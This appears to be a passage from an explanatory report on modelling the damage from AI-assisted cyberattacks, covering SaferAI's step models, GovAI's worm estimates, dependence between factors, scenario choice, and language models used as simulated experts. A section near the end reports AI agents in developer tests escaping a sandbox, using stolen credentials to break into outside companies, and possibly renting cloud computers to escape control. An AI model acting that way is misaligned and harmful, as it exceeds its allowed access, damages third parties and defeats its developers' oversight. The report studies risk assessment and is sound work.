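An expert asked about one factor at a time would say in both cases that it is equally likely to be 1 or 10. The modeler can't tell from those answers which column applies, so this is another case of Roger's complaint. Even when the experts agree about every factor, the modeler's assumption about how the factors are related changes the average more than fivefold. It also affects how uncertain the total looks, because extreme outcomes are much more common when the factors move together.

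Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If two of the factors are always 10 when the other two are 1, the product is always 100, and a calculation that assumes independence overstates it ninefold. Something like this could happen if gangs that attacked more firms took less care over each attack and so succeeded less often.

In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that many of the factors in AI misuse are likely to rise together because AI capabilities tend to improve in tandem. A system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They write that most current risk models assume the factors are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified".

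### Do SaferAI's partial answers suffice?

SaferAI accounts for some of the dependence between steps by defining each step's chance of success as the chance once an attacker has got through all the earlier steps. Suppose an attacker gets through each of two steps 90% of the time at the half of firms with weak defences, and 10% of the time at the half with strong defences. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time across all firms, and multiplying the two chances gives 25%. But the attacker gets through both steps at 81% of the weak firms and 1% of the strong ones, which averages 41%.

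Asking experts how likely attackers are to pass the later step if they have already passed the earlier one produces the right answer. Nine out of ten attackers who get through the first step are inside weak firms, so their chance at the next step is 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. This works if the experts remember that an attacker who has reached the fifth step is probably inside a badly defended firm. An expert who pictures an average firm instead will give too low a number.

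Conditioning relates the steps to one another but not to the number of gangs, the number of attempts or the damage. It also doesn't account for uncertainty about how much AI helps. An expert may be unsure whether AI is much use to criminals at all, and finding it very useful at one step would be a reason to expect more from it at the next.

SaferAI's other partial answer is to take all the draws in a round of its simulation from the same expert. If a panel estimating the four factors has two experts, one sure that every factor is 1 and the other sure that every factor is 10, this method gives the correct average of about 5,000. Picking an expert at random for each factor would give about 915.

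But the method does less well if both experts are unsure. Say each considers every factor equally likely to be 1 or 10, and privately thinks all four will be 10 if AI proves useful to criminals and 1 if it doesn't. Their beliefs imply an average of about 5,000, but SaferAI's method draws the four factors independently from the expert's ranges, so the simulation gives 915. In an intermediate case, one expert gives each factor an 80% chance of being 10 and the other gives it a 20% chance. The method then gives about 2,300, still less than half of 5,000. It therefore handles disagreement between experts well, but not each expert's own uncertainty.

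The Bayesian networks give some further protection, because better benchmark scores raise many of the factors at once. This accounts for the factors' shared dependence on the scores, but not for uncertainty about what a score means. If solving Cybench puzzles is a poor guide to real break-ins, that problem will affect every factor SaferAI estimates from Cybench.

These answers help but are not enough. If the remaining dependence mostly makes factors rise together, SaferAI's average damage figures are too low and its ranges too narrow, but nobody has measured by how much. A modeler could get a rough idea without consulting the experts again. She could run the simulation once as it is and once with every factor in each trial drawn from the same percentile of its range, so that high values always occur together. The linked run gives the highest average that any pattern of dependence could produce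 from the experts' ranges. If that average were only slightly above the original, she could stop worrying about independence.

A fuller solution would be a copula, a mathematical function that specifies how several ranges move together. Kryś raised this possibility himself, but SaferAI hasn't used copulas because estimating their parameters would add to the experts' work, and he isn't sure the gain would outweigh the harm if those estimates were poor.

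### More steps mean more connections

The number of parameter pairs that might be correlated grows quickly as a model gains parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 such pairs, while a model with ten has 45. In general, *n* parameters have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. SaferAI leaves out tactics that a scenario doesn't need, but a model with all 14 tactics plus the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage would have 17 parameters and 136 pairs, too many for an expert panel to assess carefully.

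Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for models with few parameters. Halstead and Righetti add that a more complex model gives its builder more choices, which are hard for outsiders to check and can influence the result too much. A direct estimate leaves the modeler no pairs to consider, but only because each expert has to account for all the connections in their head, and nobody can see how well they do it.

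SaferAI's model is also much less detailed than it could be. Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees, which map the possible routes through a network, but rejected them. A tree for one specific network wouldn't represent the variety of real ones, data at that level are sparse, and experts might face an impossible number of questions. They ask experts for one overall probability per tactic, even when an attacker uses the tactic several times in the same attack. They and Roger agree that modelers should stop breaking the problem up at some point, but disagree about where.

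Modelers also disagree about what kind of diagram to use. The options include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams (which add decisions and their payoffs to a Bayesian network). According to the workshop paper, there is no consensus on which type suits which AI risk. Results are therefore hard to compare, since two groups could get different totals for the same attack because they represented it differently.

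SaferAI models the steps of particular attacks, while the Berkeley group of Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposes a network that models the wider system in which attacks happen, including defences. Such a network can represent dependence between variables directly, but someone has to supply the probabilities. A yes/no variable that depends on three other yes/no variables requires 8 probabilities, one for each combination of their values, and one that depends on ten requires 1,024.

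Many participants at the workshop had come to think that the field should keep several models and compare them. They thought a model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold may need a different structure from one for choosing between safeguards. They also thought that answers deserve more confidence when models with different assumptions agree, and that any differences show which assumptions matter.

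Weather forecasters average several models, giving more weight to those with a better record. This is hard to do with AI risk models, which have almost no record to base weights on, but researchers can still compare answers from different methods. The worm report is a rare published case in which the same researchers used both a step model and direct estimates.

### Two ways of estimating the damage from worms

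In their step model, Halstead and Righetti sort possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate the chance that its members could launch a data-destroying worm in the next year and the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an attack from that class. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks. If there were only two classes, with chances of 10% and 20%, this would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Finally, they multiply the combined chance by the damage from a major worm.

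Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and superforecasters on ability and willingness, but set the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion per attack. They used this model to estimate that AI able to help lone hackers write elite exploits would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in damage. They count only the first major worm because it might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and either effect would be hard to model.

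Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents two direct questions. The first was how likely it was that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. If AI had this capability, the median expert's answer rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15%. The second was how likely various levels of total worm damage were. Halstead and Righetti used the answers to calculate an expected total, which respondents could then adjust. The median expert's total rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion.

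| | Step model | Direct question about a large worm | Direct question about total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Damage from the first major worm | Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion in damage | Damage from all data-destroying worms |
| Damage per worm | $1–150 billion, set by Halstead and Righetti | At least $10 billion, set by the question | Left to the respondents |
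| Change with AI | $1–10 billion a year more | 3 to 3.5 times higher | 3.3 to 4.5 times higher |

Both approaches suggest that AI is likely to increase the risk substantially, but they differ on how much. One result is in dollars and the others are multiples, so comparing them requires a conversion. In the question about total damage, the added amount is $52 billion a year for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster, both well above the step model's $1–10 billion.

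The forecasts for a large worm fit the step model better. Halstead and Righetti convert the chances without AI into expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters. Multiplying these by 3.5 and 3 would add about $6 billion and $2 billion, within the step model's range. However, the conversion again relies on their own assumption, here that such a worm would do $10–100 billion in damage. This overlaps heavily with the damage assumed in the step model, so some of the agreement comes from using similar figures twice.

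The direct totals cover every worm in the year, not only the first, but Halstead and Righetti doubt that smaller worms explain why the totals are so high, because they expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage. They think the respondents' totals without AI are implausible, at about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year, and they give more weight to their other results.

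Part of the explanation may be the small chance of extreme damage. Assuming no further improvement in AI, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That chance would add about $1 billion to the expected total if the damage were $1 trillion, as much as the whole historical average, and $9.5 billion if it were $10 trillion. The step model excludes damage this large because Halstead and Righetti capped it at $150 billion.

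Those who distrust direct estimates will see this as people overstating a very small chance, while those who agree with Roger will say the organisers' model excluded a possibility that the respondents believed in. The survey can't show who is right.

Assuming independence is also a problem in the step model, but there it can overstate the risk. When an attacker needs several things to go right, treating them as independent tends to understate the risk if they in fact tend to occur together. Halstead and Righetti instead calculate the chance that at least one class attacks. Suppose each of the five classes has a 5% chance of attacking in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 23%. If the same conditions prompt all of them, so that either all five attack or none does, the chance is only 5%.

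Halstead and Righetti count two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, and estimate the yearly chance of a major worm at about 13%. They attribute the two to different states, but both attacks happened in 2017, within months of a leak of exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Only one of the 17 years, or 6%, had a major worm. Whether to count one event or two depends on whether the modeller thinks the attacks were independent, and the shared leak is a good reason to think they weren't.

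The two approaches weren't independent either. The same respondents answered both sets of questions after reading the same 16-page summary of how elite exploits could lead to worms. The summary left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, so it didn't give respondents numbers to repeat, but it gave them the same account of the danger. A respondent who thinks elite exploits are the main obstacle would be expected to give a higher total when AI removes that obstacle. Agreement between the approaches therefore suggests that the respondents' views were consistent, but it is only weak evidence that they were correct.

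A better comparison would randomly assign experts to answer either the step questions or the direct question, with both groups estimating the same quantity. Ransomware would be a better subject than worms because both groups' estimates could be checked against a year of actual losses. Even patchy records would be enough to reveal a tenfold error.

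## Scenarios and feedback the models leave out

A modeler must choose which attacks to ask experts about, whether she asks about steps or totals. Any attack she leaves out adds nothing to her total, however good the experts' answers are.

### How the modelers chose their scenarios

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI describe a cyberattack by its attacker, target and method. Their five classes of attacker come from the research organisation RAND and range from hobbyists to the most capable states. Their four groups of targets are organisations with money or data worth stealing, such as banks and hospitals; espionage targets, such as defence firms; critical infrastructure, such as power and water; and transport and emergency services. They took seven attack methods from a study of real incidents, then reworked the list with cybersecurity experts because entries such as phishing describe only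 one step of an attack.

This produces far more combinations than anyone could model, so they used four rules to narrow the list. They favoured attacks that were common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones (hobbyists attacking a power station, for instance), kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably, and removed near-duplicates. After going over the list several times with four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine scenarios.

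The nine scenarios pair each of five classes of attacker with only one of four groups of targets, so they cover five of the 20 possible pairings. They include no state hackers robbing banks, no criminal gang extorting a water company, and no attacks on transport or emergency services.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that deciding whether to release an AI system requires models that represent "a sufficiently large part of the risk space". Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. SaferAI's team concedes that its nine scenarios don't show how total cyber risk changes. While building the models, the team often narrowed a scenario to make its estimates more accurate, which left out more of the risk.

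How much this matters depends on how much AI helps with the missing attacks. Suppose the nine scenarios cost $100 billion a year without AI and $200 billion with it, and all other cyberattacks cost another $100 billion without AI. If AI gives no help with the others, the nine scenarios account for the whole $100 billion rise, but total damage grows by half instead of doubling. If AI also raises the cost of the others to $150 billion, the nine scenarios miss a third of the rise. The rule about expected help makes the first case more likely because it removes attacks that AI doesn't much affect. The rules about past frequency and realism make the second case more likely because they remove attacks that are rare today and that AI might make common.

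Adding up scenarios can also count the same loss twice. One of the nine covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them. Much of the harm comes when a buyer uses the password, and Murray and colleagues estimated it by assuming that the buyer launches a ransomware attack. If another scenario already includes that attack, the total counts its cost twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

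Halstead and Righetti of GovAI modelled only worms that destroy data. They chose these because past worms had been unusually costly, many people seemed willing but unable to release one, and AI might give them the ability. They left out worms that take over computers to send spam, steal secrets or damage machinery, and worms that can rewrite their own code after release. They also counted only economic losses, which leaves out political effects and harm to people's health.

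Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, since the chosen scenarios capture only part of the risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing safeguards or finding the main routes to harm, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. Calling the totals lower bounds also assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, but some of the other omissions inflate them.

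### How attackers and defenders react

Most of the models describe one kind of attacker facing fixed defences, but attackers and defenders react to each other. In his exchange with Kryś, Roger listed several such reactions that he thinks could each change the total greatly.

In SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small firms, each successful attack costs about $815,000. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6.4% to 9.6%. The figures for the reactions below are invented.

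| | Attacks per year | Success rate | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,000 | 6.4% | $104 million |
| AI, and nobody reacts | 2,000 | 9.6% | $156 million |
| Firms improve their defences | 2,000 | 7.5% | $122 million |
| More gangs join in | 3,000 | 9.6% | $235 million |
| Both | 3,000 | 7.5% | $183 million |

Defenders use AI too, and leaving this out makes the risk estimate too high. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. Kryś told Roger that the models' biggest drawback for now was probably that they are static.

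Halstead and Righetti also assume that AI brings defenders no benefit when they calculate added damage, but they discuss at length when that assumption would fail. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. It also helps attackers write exploits and software companies write patches, the updates that fix flaws. It does less to make users install the patches, so Halstead and Righetti expect risk to rise between a patch's release and its installation. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software 90% of patches may now be in place within two weeks to three months, though they lack good recent data. Software companies can also use AI to find flaws before they release a product, which might start to help 6 to 12 months after the AI tools come out.

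Their increase of $1–10 billion a year could therefore be much too high. If the extra risk lasted only three months, the increase over the year would be about a quarter as large. But developers release new AI systems every few months, and each could open a new gap.

**More profitable attacks attract more attackers.** Leaving this effect out makes the estimate too low. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, so an attempt with a 6.4% chance of success brings in about $10,600 on average. A gang of ten making 200 attempts a year would earn about $2.1 million, or $211,000 per member before costs. At a 9.6% success rate, each member would earn $317,000. That increase would attract newcomers and give existing gangs a reason to attack more often.

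SaferAI's experts estimate how many gangs there would be, and how many attempts each would make, if attackers had AI. But they don't work through the effect of more criminals joining once they see the profits. Kryś agreed that a single number of attacks per gang doesn't capture this well. Halstead and Righetti account for less, because they assume each class of attacker is equally willing to release a worm with and without AI. They write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers in each class as a separate input.

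**Easy targets run out.** Leaving this out of a model makes its estimate too high. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against 1,000 poorly secured firms and 2% of the time against all others. If gangs attack each firm once, starting with the weak ones, 1,000 attacks produce 500 successes and 2,000 attacks produce only 520. A modeler who doubled the attacks and kept the success rate at 50% would expect 1,000 successes.

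Halstead and Righetti met a similar effect when estimating the damage a worm could do. The WannaCry worm contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. They calculated that if it had kept spreading at the same rate for another 2 to 13 hours, it would have caused between $6 billion and $3 trillion in damage. They thought the upper figures were far too high because a worm runs out of vulnerable computers, defenders disconnect machines, and a company with a tenth of its computers infected may already have had to stop work, so further infections cost it less. They set their upper limit at about $150 billion, a twentieth of the highest figure, based on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's.

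**Firms and governments take emergency action.** Models that leave this out overstate the damage from attacks that build up slowly. If ransomware losses were rising towards hundreds of billions of dollars, a government might ban ransom payments, and firms might take systems offline. Emergency action would do much less against the first large worm, which could spread around the world within hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate only the first major attack, partly because it could happen before society had responded. Society also responds more slowly, by improving security. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, and these attacks declined as security improved.

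**AI makes new kinds of attack possible.** Leaving these out makes the risk estimate too low, and this is the hardest omission to fix. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. They assume this doesn't happen today, so the baseline has no attackers and no attempts. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the modeler can't estimate AI's effect by scaling up the baseline and has to choose absolute numbers without past cases as a guide. For attacks that nobody has thought of, Murray and colleagues say modelers would need a different approach.

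They did test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims, by modeling small and large versions of two scenarios. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this shift, since AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. For sabotage of infrastructure, more attackers turned to large facilities, but successful attacks increased less at large facilities than at small ones. Most of these estimates came from simulated experts, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that haven't happened yet.

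Murray and colleagues acknowledge two further omissions, which also bias their estimates in opposite directions. They assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, which overstates the risk if safeguards work. They could have corrected for this by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they didn't because people still get past the safeguards on the best systems. They also asked experts for typical damage with a range around it, which probably understates the damage from rare, extremely destructive attacks.

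### Missing factors and imprecise inputs

Roger argued that including every consideration that could change the total massively matters more than assuming independence between inputs or getting better answers to narrow questions. For example, if a model's inputs together could be wrong by a factor of 2, and it leaves out a reaction that changes the total by a factor of 5, its total could be off by a factor of 10. Perfect inputs would reduce the possible error to a factor of 5. Keeping the original inputs but adding a crude guess about the reaction, correct to within a factor of 2, would reduce it to a factor of 4.

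This depends on the omitted factor being larger than the uncertainty in the inputs. That isn't obvious for SaferAI, whose range for the number of ransomware gangs alone is more than fourteenfold. Some omissions may also cancel out, as they partly do in the last row of the table above. Nobody has estimated the size of most of these reactions, so readers can't tell from the direction of each one whether the total is too high or too low.

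Kryś agreed that the reactions exist, but he wasn't confident that asking experts directly about total damage would capture them better. An expert who gives a total of $1 billion may or may not have allowed for government action. A modeller could keep the separate steps and also ask each expert what number to multiply the result by to allow for everything it leaves out. An expert who thinks better defences would halve the damage would answer 0.5. The answers would be rough, but readers could see them and change them.

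More elaborate models could represent the reactions. The Berkeley group proposes including defences in its Bayesian network, but the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop. The network can show attacks prompting better defences, or better defences discouraging attacks, but not both. A modeller can avoid this by giving each month its own variables, so that February's attacks affect March's defences and March's defences affect April's attacks, but experts then have many more numbers to estimate. Jackson and colleagues also mention agent-based models, which simulate individual attackers and defenders responding to one another, and the simpler option of updating static models often. Workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

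### The defence of narrow models

Mistakes are easier to find in a narrow model. Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI removed one obstacle, the difficulty of writing an elite exploit, and AI developers can learn from their answer which ability to test for. The 2017 leak of National Security Agency exploits is some evidence that they chose the right obstacle, since attackers used the exploits in both WannaCry and NotPetya within about two months.

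The model is also easier to correct when circumstances change. In the worm survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the specified ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates now looked conservative, though they hadn't studied Mythos in depth. Readers could see that the dates were in doubt but that the damage estimate didn't need to change as a result, because it assumes AI has the ability.

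GovAI's power grid report found no single obstacle for AI to remove, which shows that a narrow study can overturn its own starting idea. The report also concluded that an AI able to help unskilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose greater dangers in other areas. Leading states may already be capable of such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them, so the effect of giving them better AI is unclear. A model that included the blackout as one of fifty scenarios might have assigned it a number without examining it this closely.

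A narrow model can show that an AI system's risk is unacceptable, but it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $1 billion a year in expected damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the worm estimate of $1–10 billion is right, the system exceeds the limit and the regulator doesn't need to model anything else. If the limit is $100 billion, the worm estimate doesn't show that the system is within it, because ransomware, fraud and espionage could add far more damage.

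### Break-ins by AI developers' own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented". Some researchers say the agents were taking steps to carry out people's instructions.

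Other developers disclosed similar cases. Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies during a test, and Meta said one of its models had hacked an outside system.

None of the published misuse models described here accounted for these attacks. SaferAI's classification covers the target, since it lists information technology firms among the organisations with data worth stealing. It partly covers the method, because one of its nine scenarios involves buying stolen passwords. But Murray and colleagues require every scenario to have a "threat actor, who exploits a vulnerability to cause harm", and their five classes of actor run from hobbyists to states. An AI agent pursuing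 a goal its developer set in a test fits none of these classes. Murray and colleagues also infer an attacker's aim from the kind of attacker and the method, which here would suggest theft or extortion.

Halstead and Righetti's model has the same gap. It counts only attacks that a person is willing to launch, so it would leave out a worm that an AI released during a test. Righetti's epidemic model likewise starts from the number of people who might try to make a virus.

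The modelers can fairly reply that they never claimed to cover such cases, since a misuse model is about people using AI to do harm. Murray and colleagues treat loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, as a separate kind of risk, and Kryś says SaferAI is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to it. Jackson and colleagues had also noted that the usual frameworks for describing cyberattacks assume human attackers. These cases don't show that any of the misuse estimates is wrong, but they do show that a government shouldn't treat the cyber misuse total as the total cyber risk from AI, because a company whose servers have been broken into suffers the same damage whether or not a person intended it.

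Experts disagree about what the cases mean. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ETV Bharat that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandbox security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. If they are right, modelers should treat the attack as an industrial accident caused by poor containment.

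A modeler could adapt the four-number calculation to such accidents by multiplying the number of tests a year by the chance that containment fails, the chance that the agents then break into someone else's system, and the damage when they do. Some of these numbers would be easier to find than the corresponding ones for criminals, because developers can count their own tests and examine their own logs. Outsiders could check the result only if developers published how many tests they ran as well as the ones that went wrong. The model would also have to include the feedback that the misuse models leave out, since developers whose agents have just broken into a system are likely to improve their containment.

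The damage would be the hardest input to estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a network of AI agents linked by malware could cause billions of dollars of damage, and that a swarm of them might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a takeover is unlikely soon, because few computers outside huge data centres could run today's most capable models. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, says an agent might instead rent computers from a cloud provider and so escape its developer's control. If agents could do that reliably, Halstead and Righetti would have a strong reason to reconsider leaving out worms that rewrite their own code.

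## What expert panels and simulated experts produced

For the attacks they chose to model, the modelers took most of their estimates of the risk with AI assistance from expert judgement. The reliability of those estimates depends on who the experts were, how closely they agreed and what evidence they had.

### Nine experts for one scenario

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for SaferAI's Delphi study, and nine took part. They call this a convenience sample, meaning they took the people they could get and didn't try to represent the whole field. The study covered only one of nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. At that rate, all nine would cost about $90,000 and take well over a year if done one after another.

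Most people declined, which is unsurprising given the workload. Each expert was asked for 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), which came to 200 numbers, plus written reasons, in each of two rounds. SaferAI reduced the work somewhat by not asking about steps that attackers without AI already complete at least 85% of the time. This has little effect on the model, since even perfect AI could raise the chance of completing such a step by at most about 18%, from 85% to 100%.

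SaferAI's simulation uses the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses, so it matters whether experts know when to be unsure. An expert whose eight colleagues disagree with her on a question has some reason to give a wider range there. Murray and colleagues tested this by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between her best guesses and the group's average. They used a rank correlation, which would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened as she moved away from the group, and 0 if the two were unrelated. The experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some were about as sure when they disagreed with the group as when everyone agreed with them.

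This doesn't measure accuracy, as Murray and colleagues point out, because the whole group could be wrong. A lone expert who was right would score badly for being confident. But a confident outlier affects the total, because the simulation gives every expert equal weight. Suppose eight experts' answers imply about $200 million of damage a year, while the ninth's imply $5 billion with narrow ranges. The average is then $733 million, which none of the nine believes. The human panel's real results also have a long upper tail, with more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes below the average. A single outlier could cause this, but so could wide, lopsided ranges from several experts.

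The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers complete a step 60% of the time, an expert can multiply that chance by at most 1.67, but could multiply the number of gangs by 20. The rest of the disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty about what criminals would do with a much better AI.

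Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for the same factor, and another gave the same answers for every test task, from the easiest to the hardest. Murray and colleagues suspect that the first expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was too high. In either case, the simulation counts the answer as evidence that AI makes attackers less effective.

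### From test tasks to break-ins

Every answer about attacks that use AI also depends on what solving a test task implies about real attacks. Murray and colleagues cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who object that capability tests leave out the attackers and their targets. Swanda is also a co-author of SaferAI's nine models. SaferAI's method tries to meet this objection by having experts supply what the tests leave out, which works only if knowing which tasks an AI can solve is enough for them to do so.

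SaferAI reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. It used Cybench and BountyBench, neither of which tests the ability to deceive people. Yet the scenario whose estimated risk rose most with the AI of autumn 2025 was an amateur tricking a firm into paying a false invoice. To explain that rise, the simulated experts cited AI's existing skill at writing personalised emails and gathering information about the recipients. Those reasons are sensible, but they have little to do with the hacking tasks in the benchmarks. If a new AI system did better on those tasks but wrote no better emails, the risk model could still raise its estimate for invoice fraud.

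The human experts had the same difficulty with the last step of the ransomware attack, getting the victim to pay. They disagreed about whether an AI good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that AI skills used to improve together because developers trained mostly on general text, but that newer training methods can make a system excellent at technical work without improving its writing.

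Matching a real AI system to a level on SaferAI's scale requires another approximation. BountyBench has no official order of difficulty, so SaferAI ranked 47 of its tasks by having a language model judge them in four ways and merging the four lists. A cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking. The best system on record had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. SaferAI then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the total of the ranks stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed the limit, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

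The real system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. Nobody knows which of the two profiles would be more useful to a criminal. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and mention errors in both directions. The system had three attempts at each task, which makes it look more capable than it is, but the public results left out newer systems, which makes the estimate of current risk too low.

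SaferAI's scale also has an upper limit, so an AI that can solve every task gets the same estimate as any stronger AI.

Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would measure uplift better. But nobody can recruit a leading state's hackers for a trial, and trials can only test existing AI. Researchers can use benchmarks to ask about future AI. Kryś says SaferAI is adding other indicators, including cyber ranges (realistic practice networks), records of how AI systems behave during tests, and incident reports. Cyber ranges should help most with the technical steps, but they won't show how many people want to join a ransomware gang.

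### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI used five simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, all of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different prompts. That model also had the best Cybench score, so it was estimating how much it could help criminals. One human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

Murray and colleagues tested the simulated experts on the scenario that the human experts had already estimated. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

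The errors on quantities matter more than the agreement on probabilities, because the model multiplies everything together. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of gangs, the attacks per gang and the damage per attack were each 55% below the human ones, their total would be about 11 times lower, even with identical probabilities. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated totals may be systematically too low. They could check this for only one scenario, so they don't know whether the gap is similar in the other eight. If it isn't, even comparisons between scenarios are unreliable.

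A separate problem with the simulated experts' ranges helps to explain how SaferAI's estimate of risk could fall when attackers got AI. The simulation calculates the average of a quantity's range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 2 and a range from 1 to 20. Its average is (1 + 8 + 20) ÷ 6, or 4.8. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might repeat the 2 but give a narrower range, from 1 to 3. The average is then 2, so AI appears to cut the quantity by more than half, although the best guess hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the espionage scenario, the written explanations also gave real reasons for a fall, such as AI tools misleading skilled hackers or slowing them down.

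The simulated answers were also less consistent than the human ones. Some gave a lower value for a harder test task than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that the AI could do both. Murray and colleagues suggest that SaferAI's ranking of the tasks may partly explain this.

### Testing the simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested more thoroughly whether language models can stand in for experts. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so this isn't an independent test. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each simulate a panel of five experts, with another instance of the model as a mediator summarising the answers between rounds.

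Since nobody knows the true answers to the risk questions, the researchers first tested the panel of models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores with descriptions, and had it predict the missing one. Across three cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. The predictions became nearly useless when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, which suggests that the models had been using that information and not just the pattern of the numbers. Memory doesn't seem to explain the result, because the errors were about three to four times larger when the models were asked to recall the Cybench scores without any context.

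In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with the help of AI of various abilities. When GPT-5.1 was given the same task, its answers were on average 5 percentage points away from the first panel's. The second panel was 16.6 points away from the first, so how closely a model agrees with human experts depends a good deal on which experts it is compared with.

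For SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated panels again came close to the humans on probabilities and differed on counts. These are the median answers after the second round for the most capable AI that the experts considered:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
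| Attacks per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did. Here, one model's estimates were slightly lower than the humans', and the other's implied 13 times as many attacks. The direction of the error depends on the model, so a modeler can't correct for simulated experts by adding a fixed amount.

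Giving one model five personalities also adds little variety to its answers. In the first round, different personalities on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same personality on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personalities shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by how far different models disagree and by the spread of answers before discussion. The simulated experts' ranges on the benchmark questions contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

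One disagreement turned out to be about wording. Asked how large the ransom would be with AI, all the human experts started from $550,000, SaferAI's average for victims who pay. Four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. ($165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, which happens to be the largest gap that SaferAI reported between its simulated and human experts. The same misreading might explain part of that gap, though nobody has shown that it does.)

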